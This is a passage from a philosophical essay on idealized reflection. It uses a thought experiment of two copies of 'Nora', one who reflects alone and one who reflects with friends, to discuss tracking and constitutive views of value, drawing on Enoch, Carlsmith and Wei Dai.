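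Speeding up a group doesn't meet the demand either. Nora's thirty friends can discuss the drug for a thousand years, but most of the people who might take it are outside the group, and a discussion that includes them can't go faster than they do. A supporter of this theory would therefore treat both Noras' recommendations as contributions to a public debate that still has to happen. That debate would take place in what Habermas called the public sphere, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes as the area of life outside the state, the economy and the family where private individuals come together to communicate.

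The requirement is also limited to norms that bind other people, which matters for an individual ideal. If Nora only wants to know whether to take the drug herself, she is asking how she wants to live, and she doesn't need the whole country's agreement. The requirement is much harder to avoid when the proposal is for an AI that acts on everyone's behalf.

### Detecting an answer or making one

Whether an ideal of reflection should include the world and other people depends largely on why anyone defers to an idealized judge. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, discusses what he calls the natural answer, which is that the judge's situation is ideal because it makes the judge reliable. If you want to know the time, for example, you ask someone with a good view of a working clock, because that person's judgment will match the actual time.

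On the tracking view of reflection, there is an independent answer about grief, and Nora's reflection is a way of finding it. If the two Noras disagree about whether to offer the drug, at least one of them has made a mistake. Isolation then matters only because it might make mistakes more or less likely.

Suppose that on yes-or-no moral questions, solitary reflection finds the right answer 60 percent of the time and reflection in company finds it 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the Nora who had company is

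(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73.

The country should then follow her advice, with somewhat less confidence than it would have without the other Nora's advice. If group pressure reduced the accuracy of reflection in company to 50 percent, the same formula would give the solitary Nora a 60 percent chance of being right. On the tracking view, whether it is better to reflect in company or alone is therefore an empirical question, and the answer could be alone.

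Nobody knows these percentages for moral questions, because there is no independent way to check the answers. People have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the advantage of groups on puzzles whose answers someone can demonstrate, or Anderson's account of how abolition came about. Someone who holds the tracking view can still reasonably prefer company because of that evidence, but should be open to evidence that the company was a bad influence.

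On the constitutive view, grief is valuable for Nora only because she would value it after ideal reflection. Carlsmith, who calls this position idealizing subjectivism, treated it as something like his best guess about ethics but had several doubts about it. If the view is right, grief has value for Nora if ideal reflection includes friends, but not if it is solitary. Isolation is then not just a source of error, because the conditions of reflection help determine what counts as an error.

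Enoch challenges supporters of the constitutive view to explain why they idealize the judge at all. The natural reason for idealizing is that it makes the judge better at matching an independent answer, but the constitutive view denies that there is an independent answer. If Nora's attitudes make things valuable, her present attitudes would seem to do so as well as those of a copy who has spent a thousand years in isolation.

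One response compares value with color. Perhaps a car is red just because it looks red to normal people in daylight, with no further fact about redness. Even so, people don't think the car changes color under an orange streetlamp. They treat daylight as the standard condition and can explain the mistake when someone misjudges the color at night. Ethical practice might have standard conditions too, such as being calm and well informed, even if there are no independent moral facts.

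The comparison reasonably explains why anyone idealizes, but it helps less in choosing between the two Noras. Nearly everyone agrees on daylight as a standard condition, whereas ordinary advice about hard decisions conflicts. We tell people to talk things over, but also to sleep on it or to get away from a crowd that is pressing them. We recommend each of these for a short period, in turn. Few people would call a thousand years of unbroken solitude a standard condition for judging how others should live, although several religions revere hermits who lived alone for a few decades.

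Another response is to extrapolate less of the person. A simulated Nora includes her biases as well as her reasoning, so either kind of life could strengthen the biases. A designer could instead try to identify the standards she implicitly uses when she reasons about what to do, and work out what they imply. The result would then not depend on her friends' approval or the gloom of living alone. This idea is attractive if people have such standards and someone can separate them from everything else in a brain. But the deaths of several friends may also have shaped the second Nora's view, and a designer would have to decide whether those losses gave her a reason to value grief or only influenced her.

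### Can anyone choose the conditions without begging the question?

The constitutive view requires a standard for which kind of reflection counts as ideal. Carlsmith considers setting that standard without reference to the person's attitudes, by the attitudes the person actually has, or by the attitudes the person would have after idealization. He discusses idealization in general, but all three approaches run into difficulty over whether the person should reflect alone or with others.

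The most promising standard that doesn't depend on Nora's attitudes is full information. Once she knows everything, she has nothing left to learn from the world and can no longer be wrong for lack of a fact. But the two Noras already agree about the facts and still disagree about grief. People who eventually learn all the same things may also end up with different values because they learned those things in a different order.

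Carlsmith adds that a mind with full information would be nothing like a person. He imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can explain this only by saying that it is kind of like happiness. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, and can't tell whether he is missing something precious or talking to an alien. If Nora thought for long enough, she might leave her old friends with the same doubt, whether or not she had company.

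A designer could add more conditions, such as freedom from bias, but would then have to decide whether the bias is caring what your friends think or having forgotten what friends are like. If there were an independently right answer, the bias would be whatever led people away from it. Without one, calling either influence a bias already takes a side. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. The readers say it opened their eyes, and their friends say it brainwashed them. A thousand years of reflection could change people in the same disputed way, whether they spent it with thirty friends or without them.

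The designer might instead copy methods that work in fields that have right answers. Scientists check each other's results, so a moral deliberator should have critics too. This is a sensible default for anyone who thinks moral questions have right answers.

But Carlsmith asks why scientists' methods should carry over to values if questions about values have no independent right answer. Scientists value criticism because it helps them find right answers, and on the constitutive view there is no such answer for critics to help Nora find.

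Another option is to ask Nora, before she leaves, which conditions she trusts. Many people would have a clear preference, and following it at least respects the person whose values are in question. But Nora may be torn about this too. She might admire monks and also distrust any conclusion she can't defend to her sister. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on how to vote to decide by using the best voting procedure.

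If Nora does have a firm preference about how to reflect, it is unclear why that preference should outrank everything else she cares about. Suppose she trusts solitude, then learns that it would make her stop valuing grief for her father. She might reasonably conclude that she was wrong to trust it. A rule that treats her opinion about procedures as final would not let her change her mind. It would also preserve any social influences that shaped that opinion. If Wei Dai is right about status, she may favor solitude only because her circle admires lone geniuses.

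The remaining option is to let an idealized Nora choose, but there are two idealized Noras. The solitary one may say she needed solitude to free herself from other people's expectations, and the other may say she needed her friends to stay sane. Each could sincerely approve of the process that produced her. Carlsmith thinks such approval is too easy to obtain, since someone who had brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you grateful for it.

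A harder test would be to ask each Nora to recommend conditions for someone who had not yet left. If the solitary Nora advised others to take friends, her advice would carry some weight, because she would be arguing against the process that formed her values. The same would be true if the other Nora recommended solitude. But each might recommend her own way of life, and then the test would not settle the question. Wei Dai thinks problems of this kind need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to answer philosophical questions. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to reflect so convincingly that everyone ended up agreeing.

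Carlsmith responds by giving up the search for a single idealized self with final authority. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, watch anyone's life, and replay events with something changed. The ghost is no smarter than he is, and it is alone, without others to talk to or copies of itself. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary, and if it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

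He also imagines the ghost gaining companions, new technology and eventually a whole civilization. He would defer to these ghosts early on, but less as they became harder to understand. This is some evidence that a thoughtful person can prefer a solitary adviser to a social one. But the lone ghost can see everything that happens to everyone, so it is even less like a sped-up hermit than Firth's observer.

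On this approach, the two Noras are advisers to the Nora who stayed behind, and she doesn't have to obey either of them. They may agree on a lot, for example that nobody should give the drug to people who don't want it, and she would have good reason to take their agreement seriously. Where they disagree, she has to choose, and her choice partly determines what kind of person she becomes. She could even reject something they both recommended. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith answered that nothing obliged him to accept such a self's values.

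How much a person should defer also depends on how settled their view was at the start. Nora couldn't make up her mind about the drug, so she had little to lose by consulting either copy. The widower already has a firm view of what he owes his wife. If he let a thousand years of reflection overrule it, under conditions somebody else had picked, he could lose something he now thinks worth protecting.
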